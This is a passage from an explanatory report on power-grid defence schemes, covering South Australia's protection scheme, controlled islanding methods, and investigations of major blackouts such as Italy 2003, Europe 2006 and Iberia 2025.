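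All nine sites are wired to trip together, whether the state has lost 200 MW of generation or 500 MW. Adding more load to the scheme would not necessarily make it safer. According to AEMO's *Potential Loss of Multiple Generators in South Australia* (2018), the scheme already had about as much load as it could cut without creating new risks, because cutting too much can raise voltage far enough to trip other equipment.

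### Matching the action to the emergency

AEMO and ElectraNet tested the scheme in simulations and found it ineffective in about 20% of the situations they studied, even with every transmission line in service. In some of these situations, the relays did not detect an unstable swing. The fixed block of load could also be too large or too small. A storm could make the scheme even less reliable by bringing down the communication equipment along with the transmission towers.

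ElectraNet therefore designed a successor, the Wide Area Protection Scheme. It uses phasor measurement units, which time the voltage waves at different substations against a common clock. A growing difference between South Australia and Victoria means their generators are falling out of step. The scheme keeps the three stages but continuously monitors the available batteries and loads, so it can select roughly the amount needed. The 2018 targets were to act within 300 milliseconds, handle the loss of up to 500 MW of generation, and cut up to 200–300 MW of load in separate blocks.

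Even so, AEMO did not want to depend on the scheme alone. When forecasters expect destructive winds, AEMO limits imports over the Heywood link to 250 MW. AEMO (2023) calculated that losing 500 MW of generation would then raise the flow to about 750 MW, which the link can carry. The limit rarely restricts the flow, because strong winds usually mean plenty of wind power and low imports. In 2017–18 it did so for only 1% of the time it was in force.

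A second link, to New South Wales, required another redesign, because losing either link under heavy load could overload the other. Dayal's 2019 concept gives some points on the arming curve for the loss of the Heywood link:

| Combined imports before the failure | Battery power | Load to cut |
|---|---|---|
| 800 MW or less | None | None |
| 1,000 MW | 100 MW | 200 MW |
| 1,300 MW | Up to 100 MW | Up to 400 MW |

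If the state is exporting, the scheme trips up to 500 MW of generation instead. Dayal's simulations allowed 370 milliseconds from the start of the fault to the end of the response. Ordinary relays take 120 milliseconds to clear the fault, and sending a signal across ElectraNet's network takes at most 30. That leaves at least 220 milliseconds for detection, processing and the response itself.

*Enhancing South Australia's Grid Resilience Through Synchrophasor Measurements* (Norris, Khan and colleagues) describes a later version that combines both kinds of trigger. The event-based part detects that a link has opened and bases its response on the power flows recorded about five seconds earlier, before the disturbance could distort them. The response-based part takes over if that action is too small, the event-based part is out of service, or a different event occurs, such as several generators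 failing in succession.

The response-based part cannot simply read the size of a loss from the import meter, because the flow takes about a second to swing to its peak. It adds two quantities:

power shortage within the state = power imported + power released by the state's slowing machines

Suppose South Australia is importing 300 MW when it loses 500 MW of generation. A moment later, imports have risen to only 500 MW, so the loss looks like 200 MW. But if the state's machines store 6 GW·s of kinetic energy and are slowing by 1.25 hertz per second, they are releasing another 300 MW. The shortage is therefore 800 MW, 500 MW more than before the failure. Like adaptive load shedding, this calculation depends on a good estimate of inertia.

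Some schemes can also change the flow on a direct-current link, because its power electronics set the flow directly. AEMO considered adding one such link, Murraylink, to the South Australian scheme. Schemes that protect lines from overloading have more time to act, because an overloaded line heats up gradually, whereas generators can fall out of step in under a second. One in New South Wales monitors 36 lines and responds "in seconds", according to a Transgrid executive quoted in pv magazine's *Transgrid specialists deliver Australian-first control system to support Waratah super battery project*.

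### Failing to act and acting needlessly

A special protection scheme needs both dependability, the ability to act in a real emergency, and security, the ability to avoid acting when there is none. South Australia had trouble with security when it introduced a scheme that disconnects wind farms when the grid's frequency is too high. Some relays misread the brief disturbance from a short circuit and disconnected wind farms by mistake, so engineers had to work out longer delays.

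Adding a second detector reduces either missed emergencies or false alarms, depending on how the engineers connect the two detectors. Suppose each detector misses 5% of real emergencies and gives one false alarm in 100 years, and that their errors are independent.

| Arrangement | Emergencies missed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 5% | Once in 100 years |
| Two detectors, either can trip | 0.25% | Once in 50 years |
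| Two detectors, both must agree | 9.75% | Almost never |
| Two pairs; a pair must agree, either pair can trip | About 1% | Almost never |

ElectraNet's 2019 design principles called for duplicated hardware, so that the scheme could still act despite any single fault, and for two detectors that must agree, so that one fault could not trigger it. In the version that Norris and colleagues describe, two control centres each receive data from 28 measurement units, and either centre can signal the selected load or generators to trip on its own.

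In practice, errors often have a common cause. The relays at Tailem Bend were a redundant pair, but if both use a method that cannot recognise a certain kind of swing, both will miss it. Using a different method for the second detector helps more in such cases than duplicating the first. Communication paths can also fail together, such as when a storm cuts two at once.

### What is known about reliability

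Most schemes act too rarely for their owners to measure how reliable they are. A scheme would have to succeed in 59 real emergencies in a row to show with 95% confidence that it works at least 95% of the time. Queensland's Calvale–Halys lines tripped together five times in 16 years, which is frequent for this kind of failure, and the scheme there was not always needed.

Researchers have tried to get around this by pooling experience from many companies. *Industry experience with special protection schemes* (Anderson and LeReverend, 1996) reports a survey by two international engineering bodies, the IEEE and CIGRE. The two bodies asked designers and operators how reliably their schemes had performed, what standard of reliability they designed for, and how they checked it. *Application Considerations in System Integrity Protection Schemes* describes a newer industry survey. Pooled results can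 help identify common causes of failure, but they are a weak basis for predicting how one scheme will perform. A scheme that trips one or two generators has little in common with one that chooses among batteries and loads across a state, and the technology has changed a lot since 1996.

Engineers therefore rely heavily on simulation. Norris and colleagues first play recorded simulations through the scheme to check whether it triggers when it should and only then. In these open-loop tests, the scheme's action doesn't affect the simulated grid. They then run closed-loop tests, in which the action does affect the grid, and later test the equipment at the factory and on site. These tests can show that the scheme does what its designers intended, but only in the situations they thought to simulate.

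### Outside review in North America

North American rules require someone other than the owner to examine each scheme. Under NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023), the owner needs approval from every reviewing reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees the grid across a wide area. The owner must first resolve any reliability problems the reviewers find. Planners must then evaluate the scheme at least once every five full calendar years and check whether it still deals with the conditions it was built for.

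A 2015 draft of NERC's *PRC-012-2* gave reviewers four full calendar months to complete a review, unless they and the scheme's owner agreed on another schedule. It also included a checklist of design points for them to consider. The reviewers could ask others for help but remained responsible for the review.

The rule was slow to arrive. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, had declined to approve earlier standards because they left the details to regional bodies and NERC had not submitted the regional procedures. One of those standards called for regular assessments of how well schemes worked and were coordinated. FERC (2017) approved the new standard as part of a continent-wide review programme, and NERC's *Implementation Plan for PRC-012-2* gave the industry about three years to prepare.

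Five years between reviews may be too long where the grid is changing quickly. In Queensland, power flows exceeded the scheme's effective range increasingly often as generation shifted north. AEMO now reviews Australia's emergency frequency schemes every year.

### Is a scheme worth having?

Designers can compare the two kinds of error using the expected loss, which is the average amount of energy that customers go without each year. An invented scheme, for example, guards against a double line failure that occurs once in 100 years and would leave customers without 40,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). The scheme prevents this by cutting 400 MWh. It works 95% of the time and misfires once in 50 years.

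Without the scheme, the expected loss is 40,000 ÷ 100 = 400 MWh a year. With it, there are three parts:

- correct operation: 0.01 × 0.95 × 400 = 3.8 MWh
- failure to act: 0.01 × 0.05 × 40,000 = 20 MWh
- misfires: 0.02 × 400 = 8 MWh

The total is about 32 MWh a year, a reduction of 92%. Failure to act accounts for almost two-thirds of what remains, although it happens only once in 2,000 years on average. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

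| Assumption changed | Loss without scheme, MWh a year | Loss with scheme, MWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 32 |
| Works 80% of the time | 400 | 91 |
| Misfires once in 10 years | 400 | 64 |
| One misfire in ten causes the full blackout | 400 | 112 |
| Double line failure occurs once in 1,000 years | 40 | 10 |

Whether to build the scheme depends mostly on how often the line fails. If the line failed less than once in about 4,700 years, misfires would do more harm than the scheme prevented. Once the scheme exists, dependability matters more than the number of misfires, as long as each misfire causes a loss of only 400 MWh. But if a misfire can start a cascade, misfires can quickly become the largest part of the loss.

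AEMO made a similar calculation in money when it proposed upgrading the South Australian scheme. It assumed that the scheme would cut 250 MW for up to an hour to avoid a blackout of 5,200 to 7,800 MWh, which it valued at 396 to 595 million Australian dollars. It put the chance of a serious loss of generation at 2% to 4% for each destructive wind warning, or one such event every 11 to 22 years at 2.3 warnings a year. To be cautious, it counted only a fifth of the possible benefit and still found a net gain of 1.5 to 10 million dollars a year.

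The frequency in that calculation comes from a single event in ten years. Rare failures can also cluster. AEMO's *2026 General Power System Risk Review Report* (2026) lists three occasions between October 2025 and February 2026 when the eastern Australian grid lost two large generating units, which its rules class as a non-credible event.

Both calculations also assume that the grid would run the same way without the scheme, but a scheme often lets operators send more power over the same lines. The South Australian Council of Social Service raised this in 2019 when it disputed the case for the link to New South Wales, because the promised savings depended on flows that would be unsafe if the scheme did not work. ElectraNet's answer was to lower the limits whenever the scheme is out of service, which covers outages that operators know about but not hidden faults. A scheme that allows higher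 flows should be compared with a grid that carries less power and where electricity costs more. On that comparison, the reduction in blackouts may be much smaller than 92%.

### When schemes affect each other

Each scheme changes the conditions that other schemes measure. On 25 August 2018, lightning struck a tower carrying both circuits of the link between Queensland and New South Wales. Queensland separated while it was exporting 870 MW, which left the remaining states short of power. AEMO's *Queensland and South Australia system separation on 25 August 2018* (2019) describes what happened next.

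The controller on Basslink, the direct-current link from Tasmania, raised its flow to the mainland from 500 to 630 MW. This helped Victoria but left Tasmania short of power, and an automatic scheme there disconnected 81 MW of industrial customers who had agreed to be interrupted. About six seconds after Queensland separated, rapid changes on the Heywood link triggered another scheme, which disconnected South Australia. South Australia had been exporting power, so losing it deepened the shortage in Victoria and New South Wales. Frequency in those two states fell below 49 hertz, and under-frequency relays cut 997 MW of demand, most of it at aluminium smelters.

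The scheme at Heywood had worked as designed, but its designers had not planned for these circumstances. The scheme was only one of the causes. In 2008 the same states had lost 1,091 MW from Queensland without any load shedding or further separation, and AEMO attributed much of the difference to generators that no longer adjusted their output when frequency changed. AEMO recommended reviewing whether the schemes on the links between states still suited the grid and worked together.

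Engineers can build some of this coordination into the schemes. When Queensland is exporting heavily, cutting demand there sends more power over the link to New South Wales and may overload it, so another scheme changes the size and set points of Queensland's load-shedding blocks at those times. But engineers also need to check each added scheme against the others. Ten schemes form 45 pairs to check, and the result can depend on which scheme acts first.

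## When is it better to split the grid, and where?

The last stage of South Australia's protection scheme opens the Heywood link and separates the state from the rest of eastern Australia. By then the state's generators have fallen out of step with Victoria's, and the link would soon trip anyway. Controlled islanding does the same thing on a larger scale, but on a grid with hundreds of lines, engineers also have to decide where to split it.

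### How generators fall out of step

The generators on one grid turn at the same average speed, but some run slightly ahead of others in their rotation. Engineers measure this lead as an angle, and it determines how much power flows from one region to another. For a simple line with the same voltage V at both ends:

power transferred = (V² ÷ X) × sin δ

X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current, and δ is the angle between the two ends. Up to 90 degrees, more power flows as the angle grows, which slows the generators that are ahead and reduces the load on those that are behind, pulling the two groups back together. Past 90 degrees, a larger angle reduces the flow, so the pull weakens as the groups move apart until they cannot return, which is called loss of synchronism.

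A short circuit can make a nearby generator fall out of step with the grid. The fault keeps the generator from delivering its power, so it speeds up. If relays clear the fault too slowly, the generator may not get back into step, and the disturbance can spread to other generators, according to the review of grid safety in 2024 by the French transmission operator, RTE (2025).

Suppose one group now runs at 50.5 hertz and the other at 50. The angle between them grows by half a turn every second. When the groups are half a turn apart, the voltage near the middle of the connecting lines drops almost to zero and the current is very high. Relays respond as they would to a short circuit and trip the lines.

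### What a planned split can save

When relays split the grid by accident, the boundary depends on where voltage falls lowest and how each relay is set, not on whether each side can supply itself. Turkey's accidental split in 2015 left the west far short of power and the east with a large surplus. A boundary further east would have reduced both imbalances by giving the western island some of the east's hydroelectric stations. But it would have worked only if those stations had stayed synchronized with the western ones and the lines between them had stayed in service.

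A planned split also saves time because the scheme can cut load on one side and trip generators on the other as it opens the lines, instead of waiting for frequency to change. Engineers can also block relays elsewhere from tripping during a power swing, so that the grid splits only along the chosen boundary. For this reason, ENTSO-E's *Technical Background and Recommendations for Defence Plans* (2011), which recommends automatic emergency measures for continental Europe, has a separate chapter on line protection.

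To plan a split, engineers have to decide when to open the lines, which lines to open, and how much load or generation to cut in each part.

### When to open the lines

Opening the lines too early breaks up a grid that might have recovered and cuts each part off from the other's reserves, but waiting too long is little better than an accidental split. The scheme therefore has to distinguish a swing that will die away from one that will keep growing.

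*Measurement of voltage phase for the French future defence plan* (Denys, Counan and colleagues, 1992) describes how Électricité de France, then the national utility, intended to detect when regions of the grid lose synchronism. Instruments at several points on the grid track how far the local voltage has rotated. If one region's voltage gains a full turn on another's, the two have certainly lost synchronism. That makes false alarms unlikely, but the damage has begun by the time the measurement is conclusive. A scheme that extrapolates from how fast the angle between the two voltages is growing can act earlier, but it will sometimes split a grid that would have held together.

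New York's grid operator has looked into the same problem. EnerNex's *Controlled System Separation Study for Bulk Power Systems* (2017) summarises a feasibility study in which engineers simulated a wide range of disturbances on a model of the eastern North American grid. They derived indicators of instability, used them to time the split, and coordinated the split with under-frequency load shedding.

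### Which generators belong together

Generators that swing together after a disturbance are called coherent. A split should keep them on the same island, because a boundary through the group cuts strong connections. An island that contains two groups swinging against each other may break apart again.

Slow coherency is a way of finding these groups in advance. For small disturbances, each generator i behaves roughly like a weight attached by springs to every other generator j:

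Mᵢ × acceleration of δᵢ = −Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ (δᵢ − δⱼ)

Here δᵢ is the generator's angle, measured from its normal position, Mᵢ is its inertia, and Kᵢⱼ is the strength of its tie to generator j through the network. Solving these equations for the whole grid gives a set of oscillation patterns. Generators with strong ties oscillate quickly against each other, while regions joined by weak ties oscillate slowly. Engineers take the few slowest patterns and group the generators that move in the same direction by similar amounts.

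Continental Europe has a known slow oscillation in which Spain, Portugal and Turkey swing against the centre of the continent, each cycle taking about five seconds or longer. RTE lists seven occasions in 2024 when such oscillations led to export cuts from Spain to France.

Generator groups calculated for an intact grid may be wrong for a damaged one, because every line that trips changes how the generators are connected. *Online Coherence Identification Using Dynamic Time Warping for Controlled Islanding* (2017) therefore proposes grouping generators by their measured behaviour during the emergency. Dynamic time warping compares the shapes of two curves even when one lags the other, so generators that move the same way a moment apart still count as similar. The algorithm also determines the number of groups, which a scheme with fixed boundaries cannot do.

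### The choice of lines as an optimisation problem

Once the groups are known, the choice of boundary becomes a mathematical problem. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the scheme opens the line between substations i and j, and 0 if it leaves the line closed. Pᵢⱼ is the flow on that line before the split, sᵢ is the load shed at substation i, and λ sets how much weight shedding gets relative to disrupted flow. The scheme should then

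minimise Σ xᵢⱼ |Pᵢⱼ| + λ Σ sᵢ

subject to these conditions:

- Generators in the same coherent group end up on the same island, and different groups on different islands.
- On each island, generation equals demand minus the load shed, after any surplus generators have reduced output.
- The new flow on every remaining line stays within that line's limit.
- Each island has at least one generator that can start without an outside supply.

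Papers differ in which of these criteria they optimise and which they set as requirements. *A Hybrid Submodular Optimization Approach to Controlled Islanding with Post-Disturbance Stability Guarantees* (2023) includes both coherency and disrupted flow in its objective, and requires balance, line limits and a black-start generator. *Controlled Islanding via Weak Submodularity* (2018) minimises the imbalance between load and generation, which it uses to estimate how much load will have to be shed.

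Disrupted flow and load shed can differ widely. If one line carries 200 MW across a boundary and another carries 180 MW back, opening both disrupts 380 MW of flow but leaves a net imbalance of only 20 MW. The island that is short of power needs to shed very little, but power inside both islands must take new routes, which can overload lines or start new swings. *Constraint Clustering Based Islanding Scheme For Power Networks* (2020) found in simulations that choosing boundaries with little disrupted flow made the islands more stable.

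### A small example

An invented grid has three regions in a row. North generates 500 MW and uses 400, Middle generates 300 and uses 450, and South generates 400 and uses 350. Total supply equals total demand, with 100 MW flowing from North to Middle and 50 MW from South to Middle. No generator can increase its output within seconds.

| Split | Island short of power | Load shed | Stable if Middle's generators swing with |
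|---|---|---|---|
| South on its own | North and Middle, 850 MW of demand | 50 MW | North's |
| North on its own | Middle and South, 800 MW of demand | 100 MW | South's |
| All three apart | Middle, 450 MW of demand | 150 MW | Either, or neither |

Separating South sheds the least load, 50 MW instead of 100. But if Middle's generators swing with South's, that split leaves Middle attached to North while the two are losing synchronism. The lines between them soon trip too, isolating Middle with a third of its demand unsupplied. That exceeds the 25% shortage for which North American planners must test their load shedding. If Middle then collapses, 450 MW of load loses power.

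So identifying the groups correctly matters much more than the 50 MW difference between the two splits. Suppose it is uncertain which way Middle will swing, and the wrong split blacks out Middle. Separating South then gives the lowest expected loss if the chance that Middle swings with South is below 25%, and separating North does if that chance is above about 86%. In between, it is better to separate all three regions and shed 150 MW, provided that Middle can survive alone.

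The example also gives a rough estimate of how likely a collapse should be before a controller splits the grid. When Middle swings with South, the stable split loses 100 MW, while a total collapse loses 1,200 MW. Counting only megawatts and assuming that both islands survive, splitting is better than waiting once the chance of collapse exceeds about 8%.

### Why exact answers take too long

If there are two generator groups and the only goal is to disrupt as little power flow as possible, finding the boundary is a minimum-cut problem, which computers can solve quickly even for a large network. No known method is guaranteed to find the best boundary quickly for every network when there are three or more groups, or when each island must balance supply and demand.

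A hundred lines that can each be open or closed give about 10³⁰ combinations. A computer checking a billion a second would need roughly 40 trillion years to try them all. Good software rules out most combinations without checking them, but its running time is hard to predict, and Turkey's grid split less than two seconds after the first line tripped.

Mixed-integer programming, the usual exact approach, combines yes-or-no choices about lines with continuous quantities such as flows and load shed. Simplified flow equations keep the problem linear and easier to solve but leave out voltage. Adding voltage and reactive power makes the problem nonlinear and generally harder, according to *Multi-Layer Spectral Clustering Approach to Intentional Islanding In Bulk Power Systems* (2019). That paper also notes that one earlier linear method ignored coherency. In the three-region example, such a method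 would always separate South.

Spectral clustering is faster but gives only an approximate answer. It assigns each substation i a number yᵢ so as to keep the following sum small, without giving every substation the same number:

Σ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − yⱼ)²

The weight wᵢⱼ is the flow on the line between substations i and j. Substations joined by heavily loaded lines therefore get similar numbers, and the boundary between clusters tends to cross lightly loaded lines. The 2017 time-warping method uses several such numbers for each substation, assigns the substation to the closest generator group, and opens every line whose ends are in different groups.

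Fast approximations can give poor answers without warning, but the 2018 paper on weak submodularity proves a limit on how far its result can be from the best one. The proof works because opening each additional line tends to bring less benefit than opening the one before. The guarantee applies only to the mathematical problem, so it does not protect against errors in the model's generator groups or power flows.

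The evidence for all these methods comes from calculations on model grids. The operators described below avoid the computing problem by deciding years in advance where to split the grid.

### France's predefined boundaries

France has divided its network into fixed areas. When protections detect loss of synchronism, they open the lines around the affected area to isolate it. RTE lists this separation among the automatic measures in its current defence plan, along with under-frequency load shedding and tap-changer blocking. The protections did not act in 2024, but during the Iberian blackout of April 2025 they opened the lines to Spain, an action that RTE's *Foire aux questions* (2026) compares to raising a drawbridge.

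Fixed boundaries are simple because no computer has to work out where to split the grid during the emergency. But the best boundary moves as power stations open and close. Clerfeuille, Vitet and Lebrevelec (2000) used France's plans against loss of synchronism to show how changes in a network alter what its defence plan needs to do.

RTE also tries to reduce the need for the protections. It limits how long a short circuit may last and restricts the operating range of some generators. At the end of 2024 it introduced software that every hour calculates the risk of losing synchronism.

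### Separation schemes in western North America

The western North American grid forms a rough ring, with one set of lines along the Pacific coast and another through the Rocky Mountain states. In summer, a lot of power flows south from hydroelectric dams in the Pacific Northwest. If the coastal lines between Oregon and California fail, that power surges around the eastern side of the ring, where the lines are too weak to carry it.

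A separation scheme prevents this by opening the remaining alternating-current lines between north and south. WECC, which oversees reliability in the region, describes the scheme's other simultaneous actions in its *2024-2026 Underfrequency Load Shedding Program Assessment* (2026). In the north, which has a surplus of power, the scheme trips generators in the Pacific Northwest and British Columbia and switches on a braking resistor at Chief Joseph Dam to absorb energy that would otherwise speed up the remaining machines. In the south, it disconnects large water pumps. Direct-current lines between the two islands can stay in service because they do not require the two sides to be in step.

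The scheme is still part of the grid's design. *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2026), from Alberta's grid operator, AESO, also lists it among the actions for a loss of the lines between Oregon and California, although the table dates from 2007. WECC's assessment mentions two other schemes that can separate Alberta from British Columbia and from Montana.

NERC requires planners to design their load shedding around any island that a grid-splitting scheme would create. After a disturbance in 2011, western planners counted 14 parts of the grid that might form islands, but decided that simulating the two large ones was enough. In WECC's summer case, the northern island has about 80,000 MW of demand and the southern one 107,000 MW.

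WECC simulated shortages of 10%, 20% and 25% on each island, in a summer case and a spring case. The first runs failed because voltage collapsed. Engineers corrected the models and, in several runs, spread the generator failures over up to three seconds instead of simulating them all at once. All twelve runs then met the frequency requirements. WECC argues that staggered failures are more realistic. That is probably true of most emergencies, but the passing results don't cover the most abrupt ones.

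The assessment also found that the north had less load ready to be cut than the plan calls for. The target was about 29.6% of demand, but the data first showed 26.7% in summer and 23.2% in spring. Correcting the data narrowed the gap, but some companies still fell short.

### When an island is too small

A small island has little inertia, so its frequency falls quickly. Suppose the generators in the three-region example store four seconds' worth of their output, as in the earlier load-shedding example. If North and Middle stay together, their 50 MW shortage makes frequency fall at about 0.4 hertz per second. If Middle and South stay together, the rate is 0.9. If Middle is alone, it is 150 MW short and its frequency falls at 3.1 hertz per second, slightly faster than South Australia's relays could handle.

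Cutting the 150 MW at the moment the lines open would keep frequency almost steady, but only if the scheme's estimate of Middle's shortage is accurate. An error of 30 MW is 2.5% of demand on the whole grid but nearly 7% of Middle's. A small island also has fewer power stations to share the reserves, and losing one of them soon after the split may black out the island.

If Middle, as a separate island, had more than about a 38% chance of collapsing despite the planned shedding, separating all three regions would never be the best choice. If the island of Middle and South had a 25% chance of collapsing after a split, the controller should wait to split the grid until the chance of total collapse reached about 23%, instead of the 8% calculated earlier.

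Seconds before the San Diego blackout of September 2011, all the power flowing into the area was coming through Path 44, a group of lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear station. The overload on Path 44 triggered a separation scheme at the station, according to FERC and NERC (2012). Course material from PDHonline says the split cut San Diego off from the Los Angeles area, led to the loss of San Onofre's reactors, and ended in a complete blackout of San Diego and the neighbouring part of Mexico. The scheme opened the lines because they were overloaded, but the overload also showed how badly the area needed them.

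An island can be useful even if it supplies no customers. French nuclear reactors are designed to disconnect from a failing grid and keep running at low output, powering only their own equipment. RTE relies on these reactors to restart the network after a total blackout. Nine of these disconnections, some of them planned, succeeded in 2024. The success rate was 90% that year and 83% over four years. RTE's agreement with the plants' owner requires 60%, so the restart plan allows for many of these islands to fail.

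### Islands with many inverters

Coherency methods group generators by how their rotors swing. Inverters, the power electronics that connect wind farms, solar panels and batteries to the grid, have no rotors, and their behaviour depends on software and can change with a new setting. Most inverters also follow the grid's existing voltage wave, so they cannot run an island by themselves. An island needs spinning generators or grid-forming inverters, which create their own voltage wave. An islanding algorithm for a grid with many inverters would need to include this requirement as an extra condition, much like the one for black-start generators.

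Recent European planning work focuses on whether large islands would have enough inertia. RTE describes a project led by ENTSO-E that simulates the continental European grid splitting into several parts, as it did in 2006 and, on a smaller scale, in 2021. Its reports for 2022 and 2023 warned that inertia is falling and that a split carries a growing risk of a Europe-wide blackout.

The project's 2024 study proposed that by 2035, each country's stored energy should equal at least two seconds of its generators' full rated output for at least half the hours of the year. At that minimum, frequency would fall at 2.5 hertz per second in an island short by 20% of the rated output. In the earlier load-shedding example, a fall that fast made relays disconnect a block of customers unnecessarily. The study also considered requiring the same level for 90% of the year by 2040, but ENTSO-E has not settled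 on that target.

Spreading inertia across countries matters because nobody knows where an accidental split will happen. Even if a continent has plenty of inertia in total, a split can leave one island with very little. Batteries can make up for some of the missing inertia, but those outside the island that is short of power can help it only if direct-current lines still connect the parts.

Inverter-based plants also affected the voltage in WECC's simulations. Some have capacitors, which raise voltage, and the models left these connected after the plant tripped. Companies reported that the capacitors should have disconnected too. Such errors are easy to correct once noticed, but they make it harder to predict whether an island with many inverters would survive its first minute.

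## How often have these schemes worked, and how have they failed?

Simulations test a scheme only against the failures its engineers thought of, and real disturbances are less predictable. Official investigations of the largest disturbances record how much supply the grid lost, how far frequency fell and how much load the relays cut. Load shedding kept the grid running in three of the seven disturbances below.

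| Event | Initial shortage | Load cut by relays | Frequency | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 28 September 2003 | About a quarter of supply | Roughly 10,000 MW, including pumps | Paused near 49 Hz, then fell below 47.5 Hz | Blackout after two and a half minutes |
| Western Europe, 4 November 2006 | About 9,000 MW | About 17,000 MW, plus 1,600 MW of pumps | Fell to 49.0 Hz | Grid survived |
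| Northern India, 30 July 2012 | About 5,800 MW | Far less than the 10,000 MW planned | Kept falling | Blackout |
| South Australia, 28 September 2016 | About 1,000 MW | Too little in the time available | Fell at about 6 Hz per second | Blackout |
| Great Britain, 9 August 2019 | About 1,900 MW | About 930 MW | Fell to 48.8 Hz | Grid survived |
| Spain and Portugal, 24 July 2021 | About 2,500 MW | Over 4,000 MW, plus pumps | Fell to 48.7 Hz | Grid survived |
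| Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025 | About 2,500 MW | About 4,000 MW, including pumps, plus customers on distribution networks | Fell below 47.8 Hz | Blackout |

### Grids that load shedding saved

On the evening of 4 November 2006, a German operator switched off a double-circuit line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. The flow moved to other lines, one of which overloaded, and within seconds the continental grid split into three. The western part, which stretched from Portugal into Germany, was about 9,000 MW short.

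The relays there cut nearly twice that much, which was not clearly excessive because the shortage grew while they were operating. Nearly 11,000 MW of generation, a large share of it wind power, also tripped in the west during the disturbance, according to UCTE, the association that preceded ENTSO-E. More than 15 million households lost power, and operators rejoined the three parts in 38 minutes.

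Great Britain's disturbance of 9 August 2019 began with a lightning strike on a line north of London. Relays cleared the fault normally, but the Hornsea offshore wind farm and part of the gas-fired station at Little Barford tripped, along with many small generators whose own protection reacted to the disturbance. The operator held about 1,000 MW of reserve, but the grid lost almost twice that much generation. When frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, the first stage of load shedding disconnected 1.1 million customers. Frequency returned to normal within about five minutes, and distribution companies restored power to all customers within 45 minutes.

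The scheme worked less well than that outcome suggests. The first stage should have removed 5% of demand, but it removed less. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, also found that demand on the transmission grid fell by less than the distribution companies' figures implied, because generators on their networks had disconnected too. The relays cut off Newcastle Airport. Dozens of trains around London also stopped, although no relay had cut their supply. Their onboard protection shut them down when frequency dropped, and about thirty of them had to wait for a technician.

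On 24 July 2021, a wildfire in southern France tripped both circuits of a line that was carrying power towards Spain. Other lines then overloaded, and the Iberian grid separated from the rest of Europe's. Spain and Portugal lost their imports and some of their own generation. Relays disconnected pumped-storage plants first and then customers. Operators reconnected the peninsula to France about half an hour later.

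All three grids were short of power but had their voltage under control, which is the situation under-frequency load shedding was designed for. Rotating outages can also save a grid from a shortage, as they did in Texas in February 2021, although those outages went on for days and did far more harm to people.

### Too little load to cut

Italy lost its electricity imports at 03:25 on 28 September 2003, after a line in Switzerland flashed over to a tree and neighbouring lines overloaded. Relays disconnected pumps and then customers, and for a while this almost stopped the fall in frequency. But large power stations kept tripping, about 7,500 MW in total, many before frequency fell to the level at which they were allowed to disconnect. Turkey's western grid collapsed the same way in 2015. In both countries, the relays could disconnect enough load to cover the first loss, but not enough to cover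 the generators that tripped afterwards.

The northern Indian grid collapsed on 30 July 2012 during a shortage of about 5,800 MW, although the plan provided for 10,000 MW of relief from load-shedding relays. Of this, 4,000 MW was to come from relays with fixed set points and 6,000 MW from relays that respond to the rate of change of frequency. An enquiry committee appointed by the Ministry of Power found that the actual relief had been inadequate. It recommended that the state transmission companies enable their load-shedding schemes immediately, which implies that some of the relays counted in the plan were not in service. On 31 July the northern grid collapsed again and took the eastern and north-eastern grids with it. More than 600 million people lived in the affected area.

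If a load-shedding relay is switched off, or demand on its feeder has fallen since the last survey, the problem stays hidden until the relay is needed. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, describes an international trend in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026): over the past five years, load shedding has delivered less than planned during major events. Its explanations include changing demand patterns, generators on distribution networks, and the failure of some of those generators to stay connected when frequency changes quickly.

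Many operators have also measured the load available to their relays only once a year or less, and mainly at peak demand, when a scheme looks strongest. Some now display the available load in their control rooms in real time, so they can compare it with what each stage is supposed to cut. EPRI recommends this kind of monitoring, and finding a shortfall this way does far less harm than finding it during an emergency.

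### Too slow

In September 2016, South Australia's relays had hardly any time to cut the load available to them. Tornadoes brought down transmission lines, causing a series of voltage dips. Several wind farms had protection that allowed them to ride through only a limited number of dips, so they reduced their output by a total of 456 MW. Imports over the Heywood link surged, and the link then disconnected. According to AEMO's investigation, frequency fell at about 6 hertz per second, slightly slower than the simple formula gives for a shortage of 1,000 MW.

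At that rate, frequency falls from 49 to 47 hertz in a third of a second. A relay and its breaker take about 0.15 to 0.3 seconds to operate, so the first stage would barely have finished before frequency fell too low for the generators to keep running. Connecting more feeders to the same relays would not have helped much. South Australia needed more inertia, a smaller loss, or a scheme that acted before the link opened, and its engineers have since worked on all three.

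A more recent island failed almost at once. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) traces that collapse to a broken wire, which tripped a 400-kilovolt line. The grid survived this, as the N-1 rule requires. A couple of minutes later, generation in one part of the network dropped unexpectedly, and the lines supplying that area became overloaded. One of them disconnected, the area's two remaining connection points tripped, and the area became an island. Demand there far exceeded supply, and the under-frequency relays could not stop the frequency from falling.

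That failure could be classed as shedding too little load or as having too little time to shed it, because a small island that loses most of its supply usually has both a large shortage and little inertia. A plan that sheds enough load for the whole country can still fail in one region.

Chile's blackout of 25 February 2025 also began with a separation. Equipment on a 500-kilovolt line opened both circuits while they were carrying about 1,800 MW from the north towards Santiago. This split the grid in two and, as in Turkey, left one part with too much generation and the other with too little. Automatic load shedding saved neither part, and most of the population lost power.

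### Oscillations before the Iberian blackout

During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the load-shedding relays acted on time and had enough load to disconnect. The blackout is the best-documented case of a defence plan designed for a different danger from the one the grid faced.

At noon on 28 April 2025, Spain's voltage and frequency were normal. From 12:03, power swung back and forth on the Iberian grid 0.6 times a second for almost five minutes. A slower swing across the whole continental grid followed at 12:19. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish transmission operator's own report, traces the faster swing to a solar plant in Badajoz, in the south-west.

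Operators in Spain and France followed a common procedure to calm the swings. They switched idle lines back in, reduced Spain's exports and set the direct-current link to France to a constant 1,000 MW. These steps calmed the swings but also raised voltage. Voltage had dipped during the swings, to 375 kilovolts at some substations on the 400-kilovolt grid, so the Spanish operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power and hold voltage down.

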